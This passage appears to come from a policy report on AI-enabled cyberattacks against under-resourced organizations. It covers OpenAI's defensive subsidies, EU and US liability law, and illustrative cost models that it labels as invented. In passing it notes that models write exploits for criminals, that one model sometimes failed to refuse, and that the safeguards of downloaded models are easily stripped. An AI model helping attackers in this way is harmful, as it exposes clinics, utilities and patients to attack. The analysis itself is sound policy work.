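An ordinary small manufacturer or family medical practice doesn't fit any of the groups OpenAI prioritizes. The announcement also includes "other organizations with limited security resources," but the application page lists only critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, so a firm like ZEGO might get no direct help.

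### Turning a tool into a repair

A simple model shows why absorptive capacity matters. Suppose that each month a utility learns of F flaws and has H hours for repairs, and that each repair takes h hours. It can repair at most F or H/h flaws a month, whichever is smaller. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flaws found (F) | Hours available (H) | Hours per repair (h) | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
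| Today | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| With a better scanner | 50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| With an AI model that also drafts and tests fixes | 50 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| With a service that supplies 16 more hours | 50 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

A better scanner alone doesn't help a utility that is already short of time. The Next Web likewise points out that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has "the same two engineers." Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* adds that many operators need more workers who understand the physical equipment.

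Small teams also have more patches to track, test and install, because more vulnerabilities are being disclosed. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments, said that monthly disclosures rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 a year later (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*).

But Rose also estimated that about 90 percent of disclosed vulnerabilities can't be exploited in practice, which is the best argument for giving small teams an AI model. If 5 of a utility's 50 flaws are dangerous and it spends four hours repairing two at random, it will fix 0.2 dangerous ones on average. With a model that ranks the flaws correctly, it could fix two dangerous ones in the same time. Good advice on which flaws to ignore may help a small utility more than finding additional ones.

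The best evidence on whether utilities can take up free help comes from a basic training program that didn't use AI. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. Phone calls to more than 1,100 utilities led only a handful to start. The course was meant to take six weeks, but most participants needed much longer, so utilities may also struggle to use OpenAI's credits within the intended six months. When the institute asked what might keep utilities from acting on the training, the most common answers were a lack of security staff (26 responses) and a lack of money (24).

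The pilot is not good evidence that coaching works, though the institute says it made a large difference. The institute gives completion rates of 76.7 percent for utilities with a coach and 23.3 percent for those without, which is probably the source of the claim, cited by Cleaveland, that coaching tripled completion. These can't be completion rates, because 76.7 percent of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages do match a split of the 43 finishers into 33 with a coach and 10 without. If they are shares of finishers, 55 percent of coached utilities finished, compared with 83 percent (10 of 12) of the others. Coaching may still help, since the utilities that declined a coach may have been more capable to begin with.

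### The MS-ISAC pilot and uptake so far

OpenAI seems to recognize the problem, because it wrote that access helps only if defenders have the training and support to use it. It is therefore running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which the Center for Internet Security shares warnings and other help with thousands of public bodies. Participants get Daybreak, guided training, and hands-on help checking findings and organizing repairs.

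The pilot is aimed at the right kind of organization. In a 2024 survey, 80 percent of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Tyler Scarlotta, who manages programs for the center's members, said a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee, who probably has little time to formalize security practices.

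OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organizations are in the initial group. The Next Web described the pilot as covering more than 40 states, but it seems to have confused the pilot with a meeting that drew utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia. That meeting was in San Francisco, and a large utility can send someone more easily than one with two operators.

As of early December, halfway through the six months, there appear to be no public figures on how much of the billion had been used or how many small organizations had received any of it. The Next Web suggested watching whether the number of approved organizations grows from 2,000 to 20,000. It would be more useful to know how many approved organizations repaired something they could not have repaired before.

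The only results so far come from OpenAI. After the July attacks on water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It says teams used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked without interrupting water service. It didn't say how many utilities received support or how much of the work its own staff did.

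### Access compared with a repair service

Sending people to do the work avoids much of the capacity problem. The US Department of Agriculture tested this by adding cybersecurity to the work of its "circuit riders," advisers who travel between rural water utilities. Utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and used plain language, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026).

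The circuit riders work on a small scale. In a year, they completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts, whereas OpenAI can open thousands of accounts in that time. Volunteers are another option, but a two-year effort that recruited nearly 450 of them reached utilities in only seven states.

If a repair visit cost $5,000 (an invented price), a billion dollars in cash would pay for 200,000 visits, more than one for every public water system in the country. But there aren't nearly enough qualified people to make that many visits in six months, so more money would not solve the problem quickly. Repair visits and model access work best together, since a technician with a good model could serve more utilities.

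Two efforts come close to this combination. Project Watershed 250, a federal pilot that began in Texas on August 31, pairs utilities with free services from government and private companies. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that include its models, and some partners run the service for the customer. But OpenAI describes these as tools for "enterprise defenders," so a small utility may not be able to afford them.

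Even when experts help with repairs, finding flaws in open-source software is much faster than fixing them. In a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits check findings and prepare fixes before maintainers review them. *Daybreak*, an undated OpenAI summary, lists 858 findings in 41 projects and 263 patches, of which maintainers accepted 143. That is over half of the patches but at most 17 percent of the findings, assuming one patch per finding.

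### A release decision with two groups

A release can reduce total losses and still leave weaker organizations worse off. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 well-defended organizations have $500 million in revenue each, and 10,000 organizations below the line have $5 million each. If a developer releases a new model that can hack, the well-defended organizations use it to find and fix their security flaws, while most of the others just face more attackers.

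| Expected losses per year | Well defended | Below the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | $200 million | $40 million | $240 million |
| With the release | $140 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| Change | −$60 million | +$20 million | −$40 million |

Releasing the model would cut total losses by a sixth, so the developer should release it if total harm is the only criterion. But organizations below the line would lose 50% more than before.

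**Weighting losses by ability to bear them.** A loss of $350,000 is 7 percent of revenue for an organization below the line and 0.07 percent for a well-defended one. Suppose the developer counts each dollar lost below the line as w dollars. The release then changes weighted losses by (20w − 60) million dollars, so it does net harm when w is above 3. Weighting losses by their share of revenue would make w equal to 100. That may be too high, since a large company's losses can also fall on workers and customers with little money, but any weight above 3 is reason enough to oppose this release.

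The developer could instead wait until a target share of organizations below the line have help that works. Suppose help cuts an organization's losses by 30 percent, as in the well-defended group, while losses still rise 50 percent for those without it. If a share c of the organizations below the line have help, total losses below the line are 60 − 32c million dollars. They return to the original $40 million when c reaches 62.5 percent. The target has to count organizations that have repaired their systems, not those that only have an account.

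A one-year delay gives up the $40 million net saving from an immediate release. After that, the release saves $60 million a year instead of $40 million, so making up the lost $40 million takes another two years. The delay never makes up that loss if coverage would have grown just as fast after an immediate release. Voluntary help may also fall well short of 62.5 percent, because few of the utilities that the Cyber Readiness Institute called started its free course.

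The well-defended group gains $60 million, so it could cover the other group's extra $20 million in losses and still be $40 million better off. With that payment, both groups have reason to accept the release. If the payment is possible but never made, the other group is still $20 million worse off.

The payment also has to reach the right organizations. Splitting $20 million evenly would give each organization $2,000, which would do little for a firm that has just lost $350,000. The same money would fully cover 57 losses of that size. Insurance or a common fund would therefore work better than equal payments, and neither would require proof of which AI model an attacker used. Subsidized access also compensates organizations, but only those that can use it to make repairs.

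### The case against waiting

OpenAI's main argument for moving quickly is that attackers will get powerful models anyway. In February it predicted that many models capable of hacking, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. In September it described a narrowing "defender's window" in which to fix flaws before attackers find them.

If attackers in the example will get an equally capable model from someone else in six months, holding back the developer's model spares the organizations below the line only $10 million, while the well-defended group gives up $30 million. With a weight above 3, the delay is still worthwhile, but its benefit ends after six months. If attackers already have such a model, holding back the developer's model doesn't protect anyone.

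In September 2026, the argument for releasing Astra was weaker for well-protected targets than for poorly protected ones. The open-weight model Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network but had failed against a well-protected browser component, so there was no sign that attackers could download anything like Astra. Keeping Astra private would have done less to protect organizations that attackers could already break into with other models, though it would still have helped them if it kept criminals from getting new zero-days in common software.

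Every developer can use the same argument, and each release makes it more convincing for the next company. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing its models. The Next Web notes that the company is preparing to go public and that the subsidy would put its products in water utilities and regional banks. The prediction may still be right, but these are reasons to ask for evidence of when a rival model will arrive.

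OpenAI's framework requires such evidence before it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition also covers only severe harm, so OpenAI could meet it even if losses rose at thousands of small organizations.

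## European law: duties on software makers and what they leave out

While AI developers decide for themselves whom to give early access and whom to subsidize, the European Union has written duties into law, mostly for companies that make software and equipment. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products, the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, and the NIS2 Directive requires some organizations to protect their own systems.

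An invented case helps show how far these laws reach. A German clinic has 40 employees and €4 million in annual revenue. In 2028 a criminal uses an AI model to write an exploit for a flaw in the clinic's firewall, gets in and locks its records. The clinic closes for three weeks, losing about €231,000 in income and spending €40,000 on repairs, together nearly 7 percent of its annual revenue. One patient has a stroke because nobody can see a test result that called for urgent treatment. The criminal also publishes other patients' records.

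### What makers must do

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From December 11, 2027, makers will have to:

- sell products with no known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- make security updates install automatically unless the user opts out, where that suits the product
- provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years
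- tell buyers at the time of purchase when those updates will end

A firewall also needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, while the makers of most other products can assess their own. A maker that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Secure default settings should end the use of factory passwords like the ones on the American water controllers. Automatic updates would help the clinic more than a warning would, because it has nobody whose job is to install patches.

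The act has gaps that matter to small organizations. A maker and a business customer can agree to drop secure defaults and free updates for a tailor-made product, so a town ordering a custom permit system has to check its contract for both. Medical devices have their own EU rules, so the act wouldn't cover the scanners that WannaCry infected. Most websites also fall outside it. Contractors who only install equipment seem to as well, even if they choose a weak password.

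### Reporting flaws under attack

One duty already applies. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA and national response teams receive the reports through a platform that was running by September 14, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Makers must also warn the affected users.

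The duty starts only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. The confirmed PHP break-ins in October were on a researcher's decoy servers, so it is debatable whether they would have triggered the duty.

The 24-hour deadline may be too short for some makers. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of Finite State as saying that many companies lack accurate inventories of the software in their products. His company sells help with compliance, but the point is plausible. A maker that doesn't know its router contains PHP can't warn anyone about a PHP flaw. The act exempts small makers from fines for missing the deadline.

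### Equipment already in use

The reporting duty covers both old and new products, but the other duties mostly don't cover old ones. Whether a product counts as old depends on when the individual unit first went on the market, not on when the maker designed the model.

| Unit first went on the EU market | Maker must report flaws under attack | Maker must meet the security and update requirements | New liability rules apply |
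|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 9, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| December 9, 2026, to December 10, 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| December 11, 2027, or later | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The security requirements apply to an older unit only if someone substantially modifies it after the act takes full effect. An ordinary security update doesn't count as a substantial modification.

Organizations that keep equipment longest will therefore wait longest for protection. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, half of the devices in use will meet the new requirements by December 2032. If devices last 15 years, only a third will by then. A device can also outlast its updates, because the maker decides how long people can be expected to use it. A maker that goes out of business has to tell its customers, but nobody has to take over its updates.

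### Open-source software

Volunteers who write open-source software without making money from it have no duties under the act. Organizations that support such projects over the long term, which may include the PHP Foundation, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and report flaws that attackers are exploiting in software they help develop, but they face no fines.

Companies that build open-source code into products they sell bear the main responsibility. They must fix flaws in that code, tell the maintainers and share any fix they write. This could ease the shortage of repair work that Project Glasswing exposed. It could also make the shortage worse at first if hundreds of companies report the same flaw to one maintainer, each with a slightly different fix.

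### Who can claim compensation

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text covered only products sold after that date, and the old directive covered those sold before it, so neither would have covered products first sold on December 9. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, but the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the uncorrected date.

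Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. Germany has done so, and its new rules for apps, software and AI systems start that day, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). It is unclear how many of the other 26 countries will meet the deadline. In a country that misses it, patients will probably have to rely on the older law, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until it is part of national law.

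The preamble to the European Union's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A product can be defective because it has a security flaw or because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe, if the manufacturer was able to supply them.

The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A court must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if the product fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could count as such a failure. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut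 any of these presumptions.

Makers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. AI models may weaken this defense, because a maker will find it harder to argue that a flaw was impossible to find once models like Claude Mythos Preview are widely available.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. The clinic's losses appear to fail on every count:

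- Lost income with no injury or property damage behind it is what lawyers call pure economic loss, which the preamble excludes.
- The firewall is the defective product itself, which the directive leaves out.
- The clinic uses the patient records for work, so losing them doesn't count either.

A doctor who owned the practice personally could claim only slightly more. If the attack ruined a laptop that she also used at home, she could claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it.

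The same distinction applies to other uses of AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent harms people, but not if it loses their money.

### Which organizations NIS2 covers

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires organizations that run important services, rather than software makers, to manage their security risks and report significant incidents. According to a European Parliament summary, the sectors covered include energy, transport, health, drinking water and public administration.

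Within these sectors, the directive generally covers only medium-sized and large organizations. The online guide *NIS2 Directive* (compliance-ai-h.pages.dev) puts the threshold at 50 employees or €10 million in revenue. The invented clinic is below both, so it has no duties under NIS2. A clinic with 60 employees would have to comply, even if none of them knew anything about security.

*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* explains that the EU chose a uniform size threshold because countries had previously picked the covered organizations themselves, with very different results. Size is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to how well an organization can protect itself. A large hospital can lag in security too, and NIS2 imposes duties on it without providing the staff to carry them out.

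Most hospitals are above NIS2's size threshold. A smaller one can still be covered if its failure could seriously affect public health. Countries have to include central government bodies but can choose whether to include municipalities.

Most small public utilities fall outside NIS2. Under the EU's usual definition, a company can't count as small if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. The European Union (2022) does not apply that rule in NIS2, so a town's water company with ten employees counts as small. Being left out spares the company paperwork it might not be able to handle, but it also means no EU rule requires it to change a factory password.

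NIS2 can still affect small firms through their customers. A hospital covered by the directive may have to check its suppliers' security, and a small supplier that can't answer the hospital's questions could lose the contract.

### Who pays after the attack on the clinic

The table assumes that the firewall first went on the market in early 2028, so all the new rules apply to it.

| | What it owes | What it can recover |
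|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Careful treatment and protection of patients' data | Insurance, and whatever its contract with the seller allows |
| Patient who had the stroke | Nothing | Compensation from the firewall's maker, or from the clinic if it was careless |
| Patients whose records leaked | Nothing | Possibly damages from the clinic under data protection law |
| Firewall's maker | Reports, free updates, compensation for the stroke and possibly a fine | Possibly a contribution from the clinic |
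| Developer of the AI model | Probably nothing | Nothing, as it has lost nothing |

The clinic bears nearly all of its €271,000 loss unless it has insurance. It could sue under its purchase contract, but sellers often limit their liability in such contracts, and the directive overrides those limits only for injured people. For a maker with €1 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €25 million, about 92 times the clinic's loss, but the money goes to the state, not the clinic.

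The patient who had the stroke can claim from the maker, and the maker can't pay less on the grounds that a criminal was also to blame. It will be harder to prove that the flaw in the firewall caused the stroke, because there are several steps between them. The estimates by Neprash and colleagues imply that only about one in four deaths among Medicare patients in attacked hospitals was due to the attack, so statistics alone wouldn't meet even the eased standard of proof. This patient has better evidence, because the clinic can point to a particular test result that nobody could see.

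If the firewall's maker had published an update and the clinic hadn't installed it, the patient couldn't blame a lack of updates but could still argue that the firewall was defective when sold. The clinic's neglect wouldn't reduce the patient's compensation, but national law may let the maker seek a share of it from the clinic afterward. The clinic could then end up paying part of the compensation for the stroke on top of its own losses.

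**The model developer.** Since the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers, the patient could argue that a model that wrote an exploit for a criminal was defective. No court has ruled on this, and the claim faces several obstacles. The patient would have to find out which model the criminal used, which victims rarely know. A court would have to decide how reliably the public can expect a model to refuse such requests. Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests. The directive takes foreseeable misuse into account, but the examples in its preamble are inattentive machine operators and children, not criminals. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, and companies that publish open-weight models might try to claim that exemption.

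The Cyber Resilience Act does little about the harm from AI models that can hack. It requires software makers to protect their products from attack, and a model that writes exploits for other people's products could meet every requirement.

### Whether makers should bear more of the cost

The case for putting duties on makers is that a clinic can't inspect or repair the code in its firewall, while one repair by the maker protects every customer. In liability theory, the maker is usually the "cheapest cost avoider" for flaws in its own code, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It can also spread that cost among its buyers. If better security adds €2 million to the cost of a product, for example, the maker can recover all of it through higher prices.

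| Units sold | Added price per unit | Worth it for the clinic if it prevents a €271,000 loss in at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €20 | 1 of 13,550 clinics |
| 1,000 | €2,000 | 1 of 136 clinics |

For a common firewall, the extra €20 is almost certainly worth paying. For a specialized controller that sells only a thousand units, €2,000 might still be worth it, but a poor buyer may not have the money, and the maker may prefer to stop selling in Europe. Either way, the buyer could keep running the old device, which the law is meant to prevent. Lawmakers saw some of this risk. Before the EU can require security certificates for certain critical products, it has to assess whether this would make those products harder to get.

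It is too early to say how much prices will rise or how many products will leave the market, because the expensive duties don't start for another year. The EU has to review both laws by December 2030, and its review of the liability rules must cover their costs and whether makers can still buy insurance.

There are also reasons to keep business losses out of product liability. A single flaw in a popular firewall could let attackers hit 10,000 clinics at once, and at €271,000 each the clinics would lose €2.7 billion, more than many makers are worth. Companies can in principle agree in their contracts who bears these losses. And a clinic that can't pass its losses on to the maker still has a strong reason to install updates and keep backups.

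The argument from contracts is weak for small firms. A 40-person clinic has no more influence over a firewall maker's terms than Fisher-Titus has over its suppliers'. The exclusion also gives makers too little reason to invest in security, since they can ignore most of the losses their flaws cause. One compromise would let firms below the NIS2 threshold claim business losses up to a fixed limit. If the limit were €100,000, a flaw that hit 1,000 such firms would cost the maker at most €100 million, which it might be able to insure. The clinic would recover a little over a third of its losses.

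## American law: who can be sued after an attack

Congress has not passed a general law like Europe's that holds software makers responsible for the security of what they sell. Americans who lose money, data or health in a cyberattack have to sue under older rules, mostly state law. The organization that the criminals broke into is usually the easiest to sue.

### Why the attacked organization is sued first

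Patients give their records to a clinic, not to the company that made its firewall. State laws require the clinic to tell patients about a breach, so they know whom to blame. Lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one class action.

Governments can also take action against the clinic. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers even a single doctor who bills electronically, while Europe's NIS2 rules leave out most small organizations. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, but federal regulators and state attorneys general enforce it. The attorneys general also use their states' consumer laws.

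These cases can cost a company a lot and still give each victim very little.

| Settlement | Amount | People affected | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 breach | $575–700 million | 148 million | $3.89–4.73 |
| Conduent, a business services firm (proposed) | $80 million | 62 million | $1.29 |
| Medical IT companies, with three states | Up to $10 million | 13.3 million | Up to $0.75 |

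The Equifax amount comes from Surnow, the Conduent figures from Coker's *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (2026), and the last row from Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*. On October 22, 2026, the judge in the Conduent case asked for more information before ruling on the settlement, according to Levine's *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (2026).

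Lawyers take a share of class settlements. They received $4.67 million, a third of the total, from a $14 million settlement over two ransomware attacks on the McLaren hospital system (Mealey's, 2026, *$14M Settlement Approved In Medical Patient Data Breach Class Action*). The same share would leave about 86 cents for each person in the Conduent case. People who file claims will probably get more, because many others never file.

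Such settlements may do more to prevent future breaches than to compensate victims. Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on security, according to Surnow. A hospital below the security poverty line doesn't have that much money, so a settlement may instead use up what it needed to fix its security.

### The Change Healthcare litigation

The biggest current test is the litigation over the 2024 attack on UnitedHealth's subsidiary Change Healthcare. In a letter of May 29, Frank (2026), the federal judge in charge, counted 133 cases before his court in Minnesota and 53 in state courts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added five more suits by health care providers and billing companies to the federal litigation in August. Nebraska is suing separately, and its case survived a motion to dismiss, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Court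 Allows Attorney General Hilgers’ Case Against Change Healthcare to Proceed* (2025).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the providers' main allegations. The intruders allegedly went unnoticed for nine days, found patients' data unencrypted and were able to disable the backup because Change had not kept it separate. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but the criminals allegedly kept the data. The providers also say that Change had exclusive arrangements with many large insurers, so doctors had to use Change to get paid by them. If so, a small practice could not have protected itself by choosing a more secure company.

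In December 2025 the judge decided which claims could go forward, assuming the allegations were true. The court's companion *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) covers the patients' claims, and MLex's *Change Healthcare data breach claims narrowed, not eliminated, by US judge* (2025) summarizes the outcome of those claims.

| Claim | Doctors and hospitals | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Goes forward | Goes forward |
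| Negligence based on breaking a statute | Dismissed | Goes forward |
| Breach of contract | Partly goes forward | Dismissed |

The providers lost the second claim because HIPAA protects patients' privacy, not doctors' income. Patients had to show a real injury to sue at all. The judge found that an organized gang's theft of Social Security numbers and medical records creates a substantial risk of identity theft, and distinguished an earlier case in which thieves took only credit card data.

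The providers' win on negligence covers only six of the 27 named providers, because the judge decided that most of the others' claims fall under the laws of their home states and asked for more arguments about 12 of those laws. UnitedHealth says that some states bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. It didn't make that argument about Minnesota law, so the judge did not decide whether Minnesota bars them too.

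Two of the six have since left the case, though both can sue again. *Order for Dismissal Without Prejudice as to Dillman Clinic and Lab, Inc* (2026) dismissed the clinic's claims in March, and *Order for Dismissal Without Prejudice as to Beginnings and Beyond Counseling* dismissed those of a small therapy practice in August. The burden of litigation may have contributed to their leaving, since *Pretrial Order No. 24* (2026) lets UnitedHealth send named providers up to 30 written questions and 45 document requests, and question each provider under oath.

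The same order gives the parties until November 2, 2026 to gather facts. Motions to proceed as class actions are due on January 5, 2027, and the arguments over them run into April. The last motions before trial can come up to 150 days after the judge rules on those class-action motions. Without a settlement, a trial of the class claims is therefore unlikely before autumn 2027, more than three and a half years after an attack that left some practices unable to make payroll after five weeks.

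Two shareholder groups are also suing UnitedHealth, accusing it of ignoring security lapses and misleading investors, according to Hughes (2026) in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*.

### Why software makers seldom pay

A software maker has three main defenses against a customer who sues after an attack. First, its license usually limits what it owes, often to the price of the product.

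Second, many states apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars a customer from suing for negligence over a purely financial loss. A small firm then has only its contract to rely on, and the maker wrote the terms.

Third, the customer has to prove that the flaw caused the loss. The maker can reply that the customer installed the patch late, reused a password or kept no backups, and at a weakly defended organization some of this is probably true.

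In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to the company's network management software, and thousands of customers installed it. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle with shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company over its statements to investors, lost most of the case in 2024 and dropped the rest in 2025. Surnow notes that no one held SolarWinds liable for the attack itself. Investors had a remedy because securities law covers financial losses.

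### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make that party pay for the accident.

Suppose 10,000 clinics use the same firewall, and a flaw in it will cause $3 million in losses: $2.9 million in lost income and repairs, and $100,000 in injuries to patients. The maker could remove the flaw for $200,000, or each clinic could buy extra protection for $500. The economic loss rule and the license protect the maker from liability for everything except the injuries.

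| | Cost of prevention | Loss it would bear | Does prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Each clinic | $500 | $290 | No |

Nobody makes the $200,000 repair that would prevent $3 million in losses. The 10,000 clinics could fund it by paying the maker $20 each, but someone would have to organize them. If the maker had to pay for all the losses, it would fix the flaw.

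The answer is less clear when both the maker and the customer have to act, since a clinic would have less reason to install patches if the maker paid for every loss. Courts can deal with this by reducing what a careless customer recovers, but that again hurts organizations that have no one to install patches.

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 followed similar reasoning. It proposed a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, with a safe harbor for those that develop software securely. It also opposed placing responsibility on volunteers whose open-source code ends up in a company's product. Congress didn't pass such a law, and in 2026 Surnow was still asking the government to decide whether software makers can be liable.

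Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity law scholar, proposed a standard in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). A software maker would be liable for a list of well-known mistakes, such as building a fixed password into a product. It would have a safe harbor for flaws that are hard to detect if it had followed sound development practices. Courts would judge defects that fall between these two categories much as they judge defects in other products.

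This would work well for simple failures, because a customer could identify a forbidden feature without proving how the maker wrote its code. AI makes the safe harbor harder to define, just as it may weaken the European defense for undiscoverable defects. The standard would need regular updates as scanning tools improve, and small software makers would need affordable access to those tools. It would also have to cover financial losses, or the firewall maker in the example would still have no reason to fix the flaw.

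### State safe harbors

Congress hasn't acted on software makers' liability, but several states have limited lawsuits against organizations that suffer attacks. Ohio's 2018 law gives a business a defense against negligence and similar claims over a data breach if its security program follows a recognized standard. Tennessee went further in 2024, barring class actions against companies of any size over cyberattacks unless the company was grossly negligent or worse.

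Texas wrote its law for small firms. Since September 1, 2025, a business with fewer than 250 employees has been safe from punitive damages over a breach if it had a suitable security program at the time. The requirements depend on its size:

- Fewer than 20 employees: simple measures, including password rules and staff training.
- 20 to 99 employees: a set of basic controls from the Center for Internet Security.
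- 100 to 249 employees: a full recognized security standard.

Customers lose little under the Texas law, because they can still claim their actual losses. The law's protection from punitive damages also helps firms fairly little, because Texas courts award those damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a firm that trains its staff and maintains basic controls would rarely be found liable for any of these. The law may be most useful to small firms as a guide to what counts as adequate security.

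An Ohio-style defense shifts much more of the loss to customers. If 5,000 customers each lose $100 and the firm qualifies, the customers may have to bear the whole $500,000, although they could not have prevented the breach. Such a defense may still be justified if it persuades many firms to improve their security, since customers gain more from avoiding a breach than from suing over one. But firms below the security poverty line are the least likely to qualify, so the defense mostly protects firms that were already doing reasonably well.

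### Suing the developer of an AI model

A victim could also try to sue the company whose AI model helped the attacker, but the law is unsettled. Surnow mentions ongoing cases against OpenAI and notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used Claude for espionage in 2025.

A negligence claim doesn't automatically fail because a criminal caused the harm. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable for a burglary, because burglary is the danger that locks are meant to prevent. The judge in the Change case reasoned similarly, holding that weak security can create a foreseeable risk for which a company is responsible. AI developers would struggle to argue that hacking is unforeseeable, since they test their models for hacking ability and publish the results.

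But UnitedHealth held the patients' data and had contracts with many of the providers, while an AI developer usually has no connection to the victim. The victim would also have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonably weak. OpenAI could cite GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate in its tests, but a developer that released a similar model with no safeguards would have a much weaker defense.

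Causation may be the biggest obstacle to suing a developer. A developer that runs its own model may have records of what the attacker asked for, and a court can order it to hand them over. The developer of a downloaded model gets no such records. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* points out that users can also easily remove a downloaded model's restrictions. Even if investigators identify the model, its developer can argue that the attacker would have gotten the same exploit from another one.

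California's supreme court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by the drug DES sued but nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from the drug's makers in proportion to their market shares. That solution fits AI models badly because, while DES was the same drug whoever made it, criminals choose models that are easier to misuse. Dividing damages by market share could therefore make developers of popular models with good safeguards pay for harm done with other companies' models.

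**Strict liability.** In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed treating the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. His main concern is disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterward, but strict liability could also help a hacked clinic if the law covered criminal misuse and financial losses.

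In the earlier example of a model release, well-defended organizations gained $60 million, while those below the security poverty line lost $20 million and no one compensated them. Strict liability could make the developer pay them that $20 million, which it could recover by charging the well-defended organizations more. But if it could raise only $15 million this way, it might cancel a release that would have reduced total losses by $40 million.

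A developer might also block more security requests to limit its liability, which would hinder small defenders most. An American judgment would be hard to enforce against a foreign company like Moonshot AI, so criminals could keep using its downloadable models while American developers restricted theirs.

Surnow compares AI developers to gun manufacturers, which are generally immune from liability for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. If AI developers were treated the same way, their liability would depend on there being rules about who may use an AI model. Without such rules, it would be hard to say that a developer gave access to the wrong person.

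**Frontier-AI laws.** Recent laws on advanced AI do little for victims. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, paid to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If each clinic lost €271,000 (treated here as dollars), like the invented one, a single attack would have to hit almost 3,700 clinics to reach $1 billion, even if lost income counted as property damage. CSIS describes a June 2026 federal executive order that calls for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release. Such a review may prevent some attacks, but it doesn't compensate victims.

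### The clinic in Texas

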